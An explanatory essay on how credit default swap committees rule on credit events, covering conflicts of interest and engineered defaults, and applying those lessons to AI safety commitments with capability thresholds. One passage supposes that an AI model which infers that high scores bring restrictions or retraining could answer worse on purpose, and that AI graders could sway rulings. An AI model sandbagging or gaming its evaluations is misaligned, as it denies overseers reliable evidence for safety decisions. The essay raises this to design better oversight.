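# Designing AI oversight adjudicators that resist conflicts of interest and engineered triggers: lessons from credit default swaps

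## Credit default swaps, triggering events and the need for someone to rule on them

Some contracts and public commitments take effect only when a named event happens. Examples include an insurance policy on a ship and an AI company's promise to add safeguards once a model can help someone build a biological weapon. An adjudicator, which can be a person, body or system, has to rule on whether the event has happened. The arrangement can go wrong if the adjudicator gains or loses by the answer, or if someone brings the event about for the sake of its consequence. The market in credit default swaps has faced both problems. Since 2009, committees of banks and investment funds that trade these contracts have ruled on when the contracts pay. Some investors have struck deals with companies to default, or to avoid default, because of the ruling that would follow.

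### The contract and its payout

CFA Institute's *Credit Default Swaps* defines a credit default swap (CDS) as a contract in which one party buys protection from another against losses from a borrower's default over a set period. The borrower, a company or a government, is called the reference entity. The protection buyer pays a regular fee, and the protection seller pays out if the reference entity suffers a credit event. Credit events are listed in the standard contract definitions and include bankruptcy, failure to pay and debt restructuring.

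Suppose a fund buys $10 million of protection on a company for five years. *The CDS Big Bang* (2009), a guide to that year's market reforms by the financial data firm Markit, gives the standard annual fee for North American swaps as either 1% or 5% of the amount covered, with a one-off payment at the start to make up the difference between that rate and the market price of the risk. At 1%, the fund pays $100,000 a year. If the company has no credit event in those five years, the fund receives no payout.

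Now suppose that in the second year the company misses an interest payment and an auction prices its bonds at 40 cents on the dollar. The seller owes the gap between the face value and the auction price:

$10 million × (1 − 0.40) = $6 million

These figures come from the *Credit Event Auction Primer* (2010) by Markit and Creditex, the two firms that ran the auctions. The payout counts as protection because a fund that owns $10 million of the company's bonds can sell them in the auction for $4 million and collect $6 million from the swap, recovering its full $10 million.

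The auction replaced an older method in which the buyer handed over the defaulted bonds and received their face value. That worked while most buyers owned bonds. As trading grew, the swaps on a borrower could total several times its outstanding bonds, and investors rushing to find bonds to deliver drove the price above what the bonds were worth. In the auction, dealers first post prices at which they would buy and sell the bonds, and the administrators calculate a midpoint from them. The administrators then match the remaining orders, within a cap that stops one large order at an odd price from moving the result far from the midpoint. Investors can settle every swap on that borrower at the resulting price.

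A fund can buy protection without owning any of the bonds. The $6 million, less the fees, is then profit, because the fund has no loss on the bonds to cover. The seller collects fees as long as no credit event occurs and loses $6 million if one does. Both therefore have a strong interest in what the company does next.

The company is not a party to the swap. It pays no fee, receives no payout, and may not know who holds protection on its debt. Yet it controls the event that triggers the payout, because a failure to pay is a decision, or at least an omission, by the borrower. The swap does not oblige the company to pay its debts on time, but the buyer and the seller can each offer it a reason to pay or not to pay. In the example, a buyer who holds none of the company's bonds would profit by giving it anything up to about $6 million in cash or cheap credit in return for one missed payment,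 and a seller could afford a similar sum to prevent it.

### Why one ruling replaced many

Before 2009, the two sides of each swap had to settle between themselves whether a credit event had occurred. If they could not agree, their only options were informal argument or a lawsuit, according to a 2012 note on the present system by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body that publishes the standard definitions. The answer is not always obvious from the news, because a borrower can be in default under the terms of a loan without suffering a credit event as the swap defines it, and a credit event can occur without a default on any of the borrower's obligations. *Shrinking CDS committee sparks questions over US$9trn market's future*, an article in the trade publication IFR, traces the market's growth from almost nothing in 2003 to more than $60 trillion in 2007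 and describes how discussions between counterparties grew heated as defaults increased.

Disagreement over whether a credit event had occurred was most dangerous for dealers that had both bought and sold protection. Suppose a bank has sold $10 million of protection on a company to a fund and bought the same amount on that company from an insurer. The two contracts offset each other only if the same decision applies to both. If the fund persuades the bank, or a court, that a credit event has occurred and the insurer successfully denies it, the bank pays out $6 million and collects nothing. Banks held thousands of such pairs, often with one another, and ISDA's note warns that mismatches between the two sides of the market would significantly raise the risk of cascading failures.

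After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted swaps to go through central clearing houses. A clearing house steps between the two parties to a trade and becomes the seller to every buyer and the buyer to every seller, so that one firm's collapse does not spread directly to the firms it traded with. Because the clearing house then holds offsetting contracts across a large part of the market, its books balance only if contracts with the same terms pay on the same event and at the same price. Tom Benison, a former JP Morgan executive who helped to lead the redesign, told IFR that two of the biggest hurdles to a clearing house had been finding a way to determine credit events for the whole market and a way to settle all trades at a single price.

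The reform of spring 2009, which traders called the Big Bang, dealt with both. It wrote the auction into the standard contract, a step the New York Fed (2009) welcomed. It also created the Determinations Committees, regional panels of banks and investment funds that rule for the whole market on whether a credit event has occurred. A smaller change removed a mismatch in when protection began. Protection used to start on the day after each trade, so a firm that sold protection on 8 January and bought the same protection a week later was exposed to any credit event in the days between. Under the new contract, as Markit describes it, every swap on a borrower has the same 60-day look-back period, whatever the date of the trade.

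The committees' authority comes from consent rather than statute. When two firms trade a standard swap, they agree in advance to accept the committee's answer, and 2,092 market participants signed the protocol that extended this arrangement to swaps they already held. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *About Determinations Committees* describes their task as applying the definitions in the swap documents to specific cases and reaching factual, evidence-based decisions. ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026) reports that outstanding swaps had a combined face amount of $11.0 trillion at the end of 2025, and that clearing houses guaranteed 70.2% of it.

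The single ruling solved the dealers' problem, but it also spread the effects of a bad decision. Under the old system, a firm that argued in its own interest could distort only its own contracts, and its counterparty could argue back. A mistaken or self-interested committee ruling affects every standard swap on the borrower at once. Because each ruling covers more contracts, firms have more to gain from influencing the committee or the borrower.

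### Four parts and two ways to fail

Without the financial detail, the arrangement has four parts: a trigger, which is a condition the parties fixed in advance; a consequence that follows once the trigger occurs; an adjudicator, who rules on whether it has occurred; and parties who can influence either the event or the ruling. In the swap market, those parties are the buyers and sellers, the reference entity, and the committee's members, who, as IFR notes, can gain or lose economically from their decisions. A conflicted party is anyone who helps to decide a question, or supplies evidence on it, and gains or loses by the answer.

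Influence over the ruling leads to a different failure from influence over the event. Suppose first that the company in the example runs out of money and misses its payment. The definitions plainly cover the case, but enough panel members have sold protection on the company that they adopt a reading of the contract under which no triggering event has occurred. This is a biased ruling on a real event. In principle, anyone who compares the decision with the contract and the facts can see the error. The natural remedies concern the adjudicator: who sits on the panel, what its members stand to gain, how many of them must agree, and who hears an appeal.

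The second failure involved Codere, an operator of betting parlours and racetracks in Europe and Latin America, which in 2013 was struggling to restructure about €1 billion of debt. GSO Capital Partners, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, had bought protection on Codere and then offered it a loan. According to *Nonconventional CDS Credit Events Part 2*, an analysis of such cases by the law firm Kramer Levin, the loan was reportedly conditional on Codere holding back an interest payment until the grace period had run out. *Codere Finance (Luxembourg) S.A* (2013), the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' public log of the case, records that the European committee considered Codere's press release about the missed payment and agreed on 18 September that a failure to pay had occurred three days earlier.

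That decision was right under the terms of the contract. The test in the definitions was whether Codere had failed to pay, regardless of the reason, and it had. The committee ruled honestly, but the default was an engineered event, meaning one that somebody brings about, delays or prevents for the sake of its consequence rather than for ordinary reasons.

A more independent adjudicator would not have helped the sellers of protection on Codere. A panel of retired judges who had never owned a swap would have read the same press release and the same clause and reached the same answer. Fletcher (2019) found in *Engineered Credit Default Swaps* that an ordinary court would have offered little more help. The terms of the swap at that time did not prohibit such schemes, the general duty of good faith in contract law did not invalidate them, and they probably fell outside the federal laws against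 market manipulation because they usually involved no fraud or misrepresentation. In the SEC's *Joint Statement on Opportunistic Strategies in the Credit Derivatives Market* (2019), the heads of two US agencies and one British one warned that "manufactured credit events" and similar strategies might damage the integrity of the market. Fletcher agreed with the regulators that such strategies were harmful but disagreed that existing law covered them. If Fletcher is right, the remedy has to change the trigger or the incentives of the people around it.

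If the industry rewrites the definition to exclude defaults staged to trigger the swap, a panel full of protection sellers can still deny a genuine default. It may even find this easier, because it can now rule that the default was staged. Deciding why a borrower defaulted takes more judgement than checking whether money arrived by a certain date, and this gives a conflicted adjudicator more room to favour its own interests. Excluding engineered events can therefore make the choice of adjudicator matter more.

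Conflicts of interest and engineered triggers also leave different evidence. The committees publish how each member voted, so a regulator who knows the members' positions can check whether a firm voted in line with its own holdings. That check would not reveal the engineered trigger in the Codere case, since every member could have voted honestly and the evidence lay in the loan negotiations between Codere and GSO.

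### The same parts in an AI commitment

AI developers have made commitments with the same structure. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gave an early general account of them. The simplest ones commit a developer to applying safeguard Y if a model reaches capability X, the tripwire. In the essay's main example, the tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon well enough to give that person a substantial chance of success. Once a model has that ability, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably keep such advice from a determined user, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep a copy.

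| Part | Credit default swap | AI commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A credit event at the reference entity | A model reaches capability X |
| Consequence | The seller pays the buyer | The developer applies safeguard Y or holds the model back |
| Adjudicator | The Determinations Committee | Usually the developer, on the basis of test results |
| Parties with influence | Buyers, sellers, the reference entity, committee members | The developer, its testers, the model |

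Developers usually make these commitments in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards or for a halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that most such policies compare test results with a capability threshold to decide whether a model has crossed it. The consequence can change more easily than in a swap, because the developer can rewrite its own promise. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the February 2026 version as a substantial revision, and the company had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

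Both failures could also occur here. A developer's reviewers might make a biased ruling by calling results above the threshold inconclusive. Or the developer might put little effort into drawing out the model's abilities, so that the reviewers honestly report a low score. The Carnegie Endowment points out that a model that seems to lack a capability in testing may show it with different prompts, further training or better tools. An honest reviewer who sees only the score has no more reason to object than the committee had in the Codere case.

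The comparison has limits, because an AI threshold usually has no counterparty who collects money when a model crosses it. In the swap market, every dollar that a wrong ruling saves a seller is a dollar lost by a buyer, who has both the motive and the means to object. ISDA's 2012 note relies on this when it says that any committee will very probably contain buyers as well as sellers. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer bears the cost of the safeguards or the delay, while the benefit goes to members of the public who hold no contract and may never learn that a test took place. Most of the pressure is therefore to find that the model has not crossed the threshold. This resembles the GSO case less than it resembles a protection seller helping a borrower avoid default, a strategy that Fletcher also documents.

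The other difference is that the system being judged may itself influence the result. Codere held back its payment because an investor gave it a reason to. An adjudicator infers an AI model's capabilities from the model's own answers. If the model can infer that a high score leads to restrictions or retraining, it could give worse answers without a deal with anyone. And where a developer uses AI models to run or grade the tests, a model could influence the ruling as well as the event.

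## How a credit event is decided, from question to vote

A Determinations Committee rules on a default only after somebody asks it to. If the company in the $10 million example misses its interest payment, the fund's swap pays nothing until an eligible market participant asks the committee, through its secretary, whether a failure to pay has occurred. That participant may be a fund that holds protection, a bank that has sold it, a clearing house or a member of the committee itself. Delay can be costly, because the 60-day look-back is counted back from the day the secretary first has both the question and adequate evidence.

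### From question to meeting

Under the rules of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, whoever submits a question must describe the issue and, for a credit event, supply evidence, typically reports in two public sources. The committee must find that this evidence qualifies before it starts deliberating. Its members have no duty to investigate further or to check that the evidence is true, so they depend heavily on what interested parties choose to send. A firm that sends a document also guarantees that the committee can publish it without breaching any confidence.

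That guarantee is hard to give when a company has borrowed from private lenders under confidential terms. The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee, a body of market firms, has controlled the rules since July 2025. Its *Minutes* (2026) for 12 February record a worry that swaps on such borrowers could be difficult to settle if the Determinations Committee cannot read the loan documents. They also record a worry that, if it can, firms without a seat on it would know less than firms with one. The Governance Committee still told the Determinations Committees, in its *Resolutions in Lieu of Meeting* (2026), dated 7 July, to draft a way of receiving confidential documents where the lenders' terms and the law allow it.

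A question with adequate evidence still needs at least one voting member to sponsor it by agreeing to take it up, or two if the questioner has asked to stay anonymous. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *DC Rules*, a history of the amendments, dates the anonymous option to October 2009. A member who submits a question counts as one of its sponsors, and the secretary never discloses who agreed. If too few members respond by 5 p.m. on the second business day after the secretary notifies them, the question fails. Since 2012, clearing houses have not needed sponsors for questions about borrowers whose swaps they clear. The committee must take up these questions and may dismiss one only because information is lacking or the question is premature.

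The committee then has a few days to vote. Suppose the secretary circulates a question about a US company on Monday morning and a member agrees before 4 p.m. that afternoon. The committee meets at 11 a.m. on Tuesday and must vote by 5 p.m. on Thursday, unless 80% of the voters agree to extend the deadline.

### The vote

The secretary turns the issue into specific questions, which a simple majority of members can rephrase. DC Administration Services is the current secretary; ISDA (2026) announced in June that it and the Governance Committee had selected S&P Global as administrator. Members usually meet by telephone or video. They must keep their deliberations confidential and may not discuss them with one another between meetings. Clearing houses can join the discussion but cannot vote. Each voting firm sends one person authorized to cast its vote on the spot, and the firm must base that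 vote on information the committee could publish.

Lesser matters, such as whether to hold an auction, need a simple majority. A ruling on a credit event needs a supermajority of at least 80% of those voting. On a full committee of 15, that means 12 votes, the figure ISDA gave in 2012, so four dissenters can block a ruling. With 11 voters, as seen on the European committee in 2025 and 2026, 80% is 8.8, so a ruling needs nine votes and three dissenters can block it.

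The threshold applies to both answers, so eight votes out of 11 are too few to decide either that a credit event occurred or that it didn't. Three dissenters cannot impose their own answer, but they can take the decision away from the committee, because a split vote sends the question to external review by a panel of outside lawyers.

In general, the number of dissenters needed to block is the smallest whole number greater than a fifth of the voters:

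| Voters | Votes needed | Dissenters who can block | When this applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 4 | Full committee |
| 14 | 12 | 3 | A vote of October 2020 |
| 12 | 10 | 3 | Membership in May 2023 |
| 11 | 9 | 3 | European committee, 2025 and 2026 |
| 10 | 8 | 3 | After one further departure |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | After two further departures |

The rules require every voting member to vote, even if the question is difficult or the member holds swaps that the answer will affect. The only exception is that a firm may recuse itself, but does not have to, if it or an affiliate is the reference entity. A firm that recuses itself is excluded from both the quorum and the 80% calculation, so on a committee of 12, one recusal reduces the votes needed from ten to nine.

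The calculation also excludes absent members, so the quorum matters. The first meeting needs 80% of the voting members, including at least three investment funds. If too few attend, the requirement falls to 60% for the next meeting and then to 50%. On a committee of 11, six firms could eventually form a quorum, and five of those six could bind the whole market. To discourage absences, the rules remove any firm that misses two meetings with binding votes during its term.

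The secretary then publishes the question, each firm's vote and whether the committee has settled the matter. The ruling takes effect on publication and binds every standard swap on the borrower. It does not apply to contracts with materially different terms or overturn an answer that two parties have already explicitly agreed on. The committee can reopen a settled question only if new information emerges. After a "yes", the auction described earlier normally follows within 30 days of the request. The committee must hold one if at least 300 contracts would settle through it and at least five of the committee's dealers are parties to them.

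### A smaller committee

The committee was meant to have ten banks, which the rules call dealers, and five investment funds. By October 2020 it had 14 voters, according to the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* (2020). IFR's *Credit Suisse saga exposes CDS market’s creaking infrastructure* reports that the hedge fund Cyrus Capital then left in 2022 and the asset manager AllianceBernstein in April 2023, leaving nine dealers and three funds. IFR links the decline to the shrinking of the swap market. UBS had given up its seat years earlier after cutting back its swap trading, and in 2023 it took over Credit Suisse, which still had a seat.

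DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) lists the committees' members from 29 April 2026. Seven dealers vote in every region: Bank of America, Barclays, BNP Paribas, Citibank, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. Mizuho votes as a regional dealer everywhere except Australia and New Zealand. The three voting funds are Citadel, Elliott and PIMCO. Most regions, including Europe, therefore have 11 voters, while Australia and New Zealand has ten. Two clearing houses, ICE Clear Credit and LCH, attend without votes.

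The threshold is still 80%, but the protection it gives has changed as seats have fallen empty. When the first of the 15 seats emptied, the number of dissenters needed to block a decision dropped from four to three. It is still three, which is a larger share of the current 11 firms than of 14. The number of firms needed to force a decision through has gradually fallen from 12 to nine.

The balance between dealers and funds has shifted further toward the dealers. On a full committee, ten dealers voting together would still need two of the five funds to reach 12 votes, so the funds could block a decision even if one of them sided with the dealers. On the 2026 committee, eight dealers need only one fund to reach nine votes, so the funds can block them only if all three vote together. The first-meeting quorum fails if any one of the three funds is absent.

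A provision meant to keep dealers and funds in proportion could make this worse. When there are fewer than ten dealers, the rules remove one fund at random for every two missing dealers. With eight dealers, a full set of five funds would fall to four. Applied literally to the 2026 membership, the provision would leave eight dealers and two funds, giving the dealers exactly 80% of the votes, enough to settle any question alone. Since 11 firms voted in the European cases of 2025 and 2026, the committee has evidently not applied the provision that way.

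A smaller panel is also more likely to lean to one side by chance, which weakens ISDA's assurance that it will include both buyers and sellers. If each firm were equally likely to be a net buyer or a net seller on a given borrower, independently of the others, the probability that one side holds at least 80% of the votes would be about 3.5% with 15 voters and 6.5% with 11. The real figures are probably higher, because banks that serve similar clients may well hold similar positions.

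Athanassios Diplas, a former bank trader who helped to design the market's infrastructure, told IFR in 2023 that the committee did not need "drastic surgery". He argued that its main principles were breadth of expertise and freedom from domination by either buyers or sellers, and that a larger membership made it easier to reach a supermajority and avoid outside arbitration. IFR judged that the reduced committee had so far "muddled through" and produced the results that most traders expected. This is mildly reassuring, but the committee's size matters in close cases, and 11 firms would answer an easy question the same way as 15.

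### When asking the question moves the price

A buyer of protection can profit without a credit event if the price of protection rises and the buyer sells in time. A question to the committee can cause that rise, as the Credit Suisse case of May 2023 showed.

UBS's emergency takeover had wiped out SFr16 billion of Credit Suisse's Additional Tier 1 bonds, a kind of bank debt designed to absorb losses early. Hedge funds including Diameter Capital and FourSixThree Capital bought large amounts of protection that would pay if the committee found a credit event. The committee was asked whether the write-off amounted to a "government intervention" credit event, which covers losses that public authorities impose on creditors. The answer depended on whether an older £250 million bond, which had already matured, ranked above the bonds that had been wiped out. Most observers thought the committee was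 unlikely to answer "yes".

The annual price of five-year protection on Credit Suisse's subordinated debt still rose, from below 250 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at the start of the month to 378 on the Monday before the ruling. On Wednesday the committee voted no, 11 to 0, with Credit Suisse standing aside, and by Friday the price had fallen to 193.

A fund that bought $10 million of protection at 250 and sold matching protection at 378 would pay 2.5% a year on one contract and collect 3.78% on the other. It would gain $128,000 a year, or up to $640,000 over five years before discounting. If it had waited until Friday and sold at 193, it would have locked in a loss of $57,000 a year. IFR notes that funds may have made money if they sold near the peak, but it does not identify any that did. The price rise also does not prove that anyone asked the question to cause it, since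 a holder of protection with an honest but weak claim would have asked the same thing.

The incentive exists whatever the motive was in this case. Submitting a question requires public evidence and one or two sponsors, and the questioner can remain anonymous. The tactic can be profitable even if the committee rules correctly and the decision isn't close. But it works only while traders think the question might succeed. When the committee received a second question on the Thursday after the ruling, about whether Credit Suisse had suffered a bankruptcy credit event, the price barely moved.

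This is a third way to profit from an adjudicator, alongside influencing the ruling and engineering the event, and a high voting threshold does not protect against it. The available defences are choosing which questions the committee accepts and when announcements are made. At the February 2026 meeting, members of the Governance Committee suggested releasing major decisions at least an hour after the market closes, so that traders could digest them before the next session.

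### The rule changes proposed in 2026

In spring 2026 the Governance Committee consulted on three amendments. The first would make it easier to get a question heard. Market participants had asked for automatic acceptance of questions about heavily traded borrowers. The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee's *Minutes* (2025) for 1 December record a plan to include safeguards against abuse, such as automatically accepting only the first question on a borrower. In February, members pointed out the risk that accepting or publishing a question could move the market.

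In March, the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees (2026) circulated a draft that would remove the need for a sponsor if the borrower belongs to a swap index or a clearing house clears swaps on it. The exemption would not apply if the committee was already considering a related question, and the questioner would have to certify that the borrower qualifies. The draft left the exact list of borrowers open, and some committee members objected that an alternative based on the 1,000 most traded names in each region was too broad.

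Automatic acceptance would prevent members from blocking an inconvenient question by staying silent for two days. It would also remove a check on questions asked to move the price. The draft lets the committee dismiss a question that lacks "a bona fide basis", but dismissal needs 80% of the votes, so three firms on a committee of 11 could prevent a spurious question from being dismissed. Limiting the rule to widely traded borrowers helps somewhat, since one fund's purchases are less likely to move prices in a busy market.

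The second amendment concerns the reasons committees give for their decisions. The committees have published statements after some meetings since 2012, but these can be brief. Under the draft, a committee that settles a question "will seek to publish" the main factors behind its decision, with particular attention to new issues. This is weaker than the "mandatory decision statements" proposed in the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee's *CDS GC Meeting Minutes* (2025) for October. The statement would not attribute views to particular firms, and it would leave out dissenting views unless the voting members agreed unanimously to include them. Votes are public, so outsiders could see which firms had dissented, but they would not normally learn why, and a regulator would need those reasons to tell an honest disagreement from a self-interested one.

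The third would return some power over the rules to the committee hearing a case. When the Governance Committee took over rule-making in July 2025, the Determinations Committees lost the ability to fix procedural problems mid-case. The draft would let them amend the rules for a single live question if 80% of voters agreed that the change concerned a "limited matter" and 80% then approved it. Limited matters include administrative and procedural points, but also anything whose resolution would serve "market efficiency" or the "general interest of the market", which could cover a great deal. The public would have about a week to comment, though a unanimous committee could shorten or skip the comment period for procedural points. Any group large enough to use the power could already decide the credit event itself, so the greater risk is probably to later steps, such as setting the terms of the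 auction.

The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for 27 April record the vote to publish all three drafts, and the comment period closed on 30 May. The resolutions of 7 July dealt with other subjects. On 26 October the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' website still listed the amendments as drafts. It also showed agendas for Governance Committee meetings on 17 September and 27 October, but whether the amendments were adopted at either meeting is unconfirmed.

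## Committee members with money at stake: safeguards, evidence and reform

None of the amendments drafted in 2026 would change who votes or let a member recuse itself because it had a financial stake in the answer. In July 2014 the committee was asked whether Argentina had defaulted. If the answer was "yes", protection buyers would be due up to $532 million. One of those buyers was Elliott Management, a hedge fund that had a seat on the committee and had long fought Argentina over unpaid bonds. According to a 2015 Bloomberg investigation carried by the NZ Herald, Elliott's representative asked to be recused, which no member had done before. The rules did not allow it, and Elliott joined a unanimous "yes" vote.

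### The original case for interested members

The people who designed the committees in 2009 knew that members would have conflicts of interest. Athanassios Diplas, then a risk officer at Deutsche Bank, told Bloomberg that the group had considered the problem but cared most about finding people who knew the product. *CDS market revamp aims to fix the (de)faults*, an article on Risk.net, says the designers also assumed that active traders would have enough invested in the market's future to want correct decisions, and that a panel of the largest traders would include both buyers and sellers of protection, so somebody would argue each side. Compulsory voting fitted this design. People at the member firms told Bloomberg that if every firm with a conflict stepped aside, there might be nobody left to decide.

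The argument from expertise is weaker than it was. In December 2023 ISDA commissioned an outside review of the committees from the law firm Linklaters. The resulting *Report on the Function, Governance and Membership* (2024) found that the people who attend meetings are now invariably lawyers, mainly because firms have to manage their conflicts. Linklaters considers this a strength, since the main work is to establish the facts, interpret the definitions and apply them to the facts. But if the job is legal interpretation, the lawyers who do it need not work for firms that hold the swaps. Some questions still require traders' knowledge, such as whether an auction would attract enough bids, but an independent panel could consult traders on those.

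A stake in the market's future gives members a reason for restraint, but the gain from a biased ruling can outweigh it. Linklaters heard the argument that a reading of the contract that helps a firm today may hurt it in a later case, when it holds the opposite position. But a firm keeps the whole gain on its own contracts and shares the damage with everyone else. If a biased ruling saved one member $50 million and cost the market $200 million in future profits, a tenth of which that member would have earned, the member would still be $30 million better off.

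Buyers and sellers offset one another across the market as a whole, but not necessarily among the committee's 11 firms. If the members have together bought $300 million of protection on a company from insurers and funds outside the committee, all of them could gain from a "yes". Even if the committee has five buyers and six sellers, their stakes may be very unequal. One buyer with $200 million at stake has far more reason to press its case than six sellers with $5 million each.

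Recruiting more investment funds would not necessarily restore the balance. Linklaters points out that funds are more likely than dealers to hold positions that bet on one outcome. This also lends some support to the existing design, since a dealer that has bought protection from one client and sold it to another may gain or lose very little from the vote.

### What each safeguard can stop

The 80% threshold stops a few firms from imposing an answer, but it offers little protection when most members lean the same way. It also depends on dissenters being willing to vote against the rest. According to Bloomberg's sources, an ISDA official often took an informal poll before the formal vote, which let members see which way the panel was leaning, align their positions and avoid sending the question to outside lawyers.

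Votes are published to hold firms accountable for implausible decisions. In its reply to Bloomberg, ISDA argued that anyone can compare a vote with the contract definitions and the evidence, which are also public. But several people told Linklaters that members are reluctant to cast a minority vote, because other traders have criticized dissenters or accused them of voting for their own profit. The two safeguards therefore conflict, because the threshold depends on honest dissent and publishing votes without reasons makes dissent look suspicious. Linklaters had no reason to believe that this reluctance had changed any ruling, although it thought the wish for unanimity slowed down the complex ones. It recommended publishing the reasons on both sides, which goes further than the 2026 draft.

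The rules on who may represent a firm date from January 2016, when the committees voted to tighten their conduct standards. Each member firm must have written policies for identifying and managing conflicts and for deciding how to vote (ISDA, 2016). Its representative may not work in a department that trades, lends, invests or advises, unless the firm is satisfied that the person's role is independent of that business. The firm must keep these policies for at least five years.

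These rules keep traders out of the meeting, but the representative may still know the firm's net position on the borrower. Linklaters calls this "precisely the information that is capable of influencing the decision". A trader may also discuss the case with the representative beforehand, and the rules do not prohibit lobbying for a particular answer. Some members told Linklaters that they keep the net position from their representatives. They can stop doing so at any time, and other firms cannot see whether they follow the practice.

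No one outside a member firm routinely checks its conflict-of-interest policies. Members promise the committee secretary that their policies are suitable, but the secretary doesn't test the promise and has no way to enforce it. One regulator reminded Linklaters that the banks whose submissions were used to calculate LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, also had conflict policies, and that the rate was manipulated anyway.

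Regulators' access to trading data is the only safeguard that lets anyone compare votes with positions. ISDA says that authorities can see the exposures and votes of the firms they supervise for every credit event. That should deter flagrant abuse, but it works after the fact, and each authority sees only its own firms, while the committee's members come from several countries. A vote that matches a firm's position also proves little, because the firm would vote that way whether its claim was good or bad. Regulators do not seem to think their access is enough. Most of those Linklaters interviewed named conflicts of interest as their main concern about the committees, and they stressed that their failure to intervene did not mean they were content.

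### What the voting record can show

ISDA has defended the committees for years by pointing to their record. In 2012 it quoted a New York Times article's concession that there was no evidence of corruption by the big banks, and added that most decisions were unanimous or nearly so. The people Linklaters consulted broadly agreed that the committees usually reach the right answer. But nine of the organizations consulted were committee members, and ISDA had asked Linklaters not to review the substance of any decision. The lack of evidence would be more reassuring if someone independent had checked the decisions for signs of corruption.

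The voting record is evidence against the crudest kind of bias, in which members routinely vote for whatever pays them. If they did, and each committee contained both buyers and sellers, votes would often split and go to external review. Bloomberg counted two such referrals among more than 1,000 decisions in the first six years, and Linklaters counted four by April 2024. Either members seldom vote for whatever pays them, or the mix of positions is less even than ISDA assumes, or members settle their differences before the formal vote.

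No published study appears to match members' votes with their swap positions. The votes are public, but outsiders cannot see the positions. Even a researcher who had both would learn little from unanimous decisions, because when all 11 firms vote "no" there is no difference between net buyers and net sellers of protection to measure. The researcher would have to compare cases instead, to see whether committees made up mostly of sellers voted "no" more often than committees made up mostly of buyers when the evidence was equally strong. Since most questions are easy, the result would depend on the few hard ones.

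The Argentina case includes a rare recorded disagreement among committee members. After the ruling, the committee had to choose which bonds would go into the auction, and some members wanted to include low-priced yen bonds, which would raise the payout. The asset manager Pimco cast the only vote against the plan and lost. Bloomberg found that Pimco's $95.5 billion Total Return Fund had sold protection on an index that included Argentina, so it stood to pay more if the yen bonds were included. Pimco may have been protecting its fund, or it may have sincerely thought the bonds did not belong in the auction. Elliott's vote for a default had matched its interests just as closely, but it attracted less suspicion because every other member had voted the same way.

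### The auction that sets the payout

Some dealers on the committee can influence the outcome a second time, because their quotes set the auction's midpoint. They may also hold swaps that settle at the final price. A dealer that has sold more protection than it has bought wants that price to be high, while a net buyer wants it to be low.

Chernov, Gorbenko and Makarov found in *CDS Auctions* that auctions undervalued bonds by an average of 10% on the day. In the $10 million example, a bond with a fair price of 40 cents would sell for 36, and the payout would rise from $6 million to $6.4 million. A fund that owned the bonds and sold them in the auction would be no better off, because the extra $400,000 from the swap would offset the lower sale price. A swap buyer with no bonds would gain $400,000 at the swap seller's expense.

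Du and Zhu cite Gupta and Sundaram, who studied US corporate defaults and found that auctions produce information critical to later market prices. But the average bias in those auctions exceeded 20%, which would move at least $800,000 in the example.

Auction prices can be biased without a conspiracy, because bidders who fear overpaying for a defaulted bond will bid low. In *Are CDS Auctions Biased and Inefficient?*, Du and Zhu trace the bias to the auction's design, which prevents some investors from helping to set the price. The cap on how far the final price can move from the midpoint also gives the dealers who set that midpoint a large influence on what everyone is paid. Du and Zhu propose a double auction to produce more efficient prices.

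In June 2021, the New Mexico State Investment Council, which invests public money, alleged collusion among major dealers. *‘Cartel Profits’*, a summary of its 133-page complaint, describes claims that the dealers had conspired for years to manipulate final auction prices and had taken billions from other investors. Risk.net reported in *CDS auction-rigging lawsuit set to proceed* that a judge had refused to dismiss the case against ten banks. The judge later paused the case while a New York court considered whether an older settlement covered the same claims.

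Sullivan & Cromwell, which defended Barclays, reports in *S&C Prevails for Barclays in Credit Default Swap Litigation* (2024) that Judge Denise Cote in New York barred the New Mexico plaintiffs from pursuing their claims because a 2015 class settlement had released those claims. The order covers conduct before June 2014, according to MLex's *Bank of America, JPMorgan, others gets US appeal dismissed in antitrust case* (2025). In the latest reported ruling, in May 2025, a federal appeals court dismissed an appeal for lack of jurisdiction. The litigation has so far concerned the scope of the 2015 settlement, and the courts have not decided whether any dealer manipulated an auction.

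### The Linklaters proposals and the objections

The regulators Linklaters interviewed preferred to send almost every credit event question to an independent panel. Linklaters saw the attraction but advised giving independent people a smaller role first and expanding it if they did well. It proposed adding up to three independent voting members to the committee, ideally lawyers with experience of financial markets, such as retired judges, and having one of them chair the meetings. It also proposed letting a simple majority of the committee refer a difficult question to a separate panel of lawyers before any vote. That panel would decide from the committee's own papers, without the written and oral advocacy that external review involves.

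Linklaters chose three independent members so that, voting together, they could block a supermajority. But three would not have been enough on the committee it recommended, which also had eight dealers and four funds. Those 12 members would have exactly 80% of the 15 votes, enough to settle any question. Three independent members could block a decision on a committee of the 2026 size, where adding them would make 14 voters and a decision would need 12 votes.

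Linklaters wanted to bar representatives from knowing their firm's net position and from discussing the merits of a case with its traders. It also wanted to let firms recuse themselves over a conflict, as Elliott had tried to do. A new governance body would be able to send auditors to check that members were following the rules.

Cost was one objection. Paul Allan of A&O Shearman, a law firm that advises the committees, said at an ISDA meeting in May 2025 that finding retired English judges to sit on panels was "not that easy or cheap" (IFR, *Regulators keen to make CDS panel 'completely independent'*, 2025). Linklaters expected the extra cost to be small compared with the total cost of the process. The dealers on the committees currently pay for the whole process, which Linklaters considers unfair. It suggested a levy on swap trades instead.

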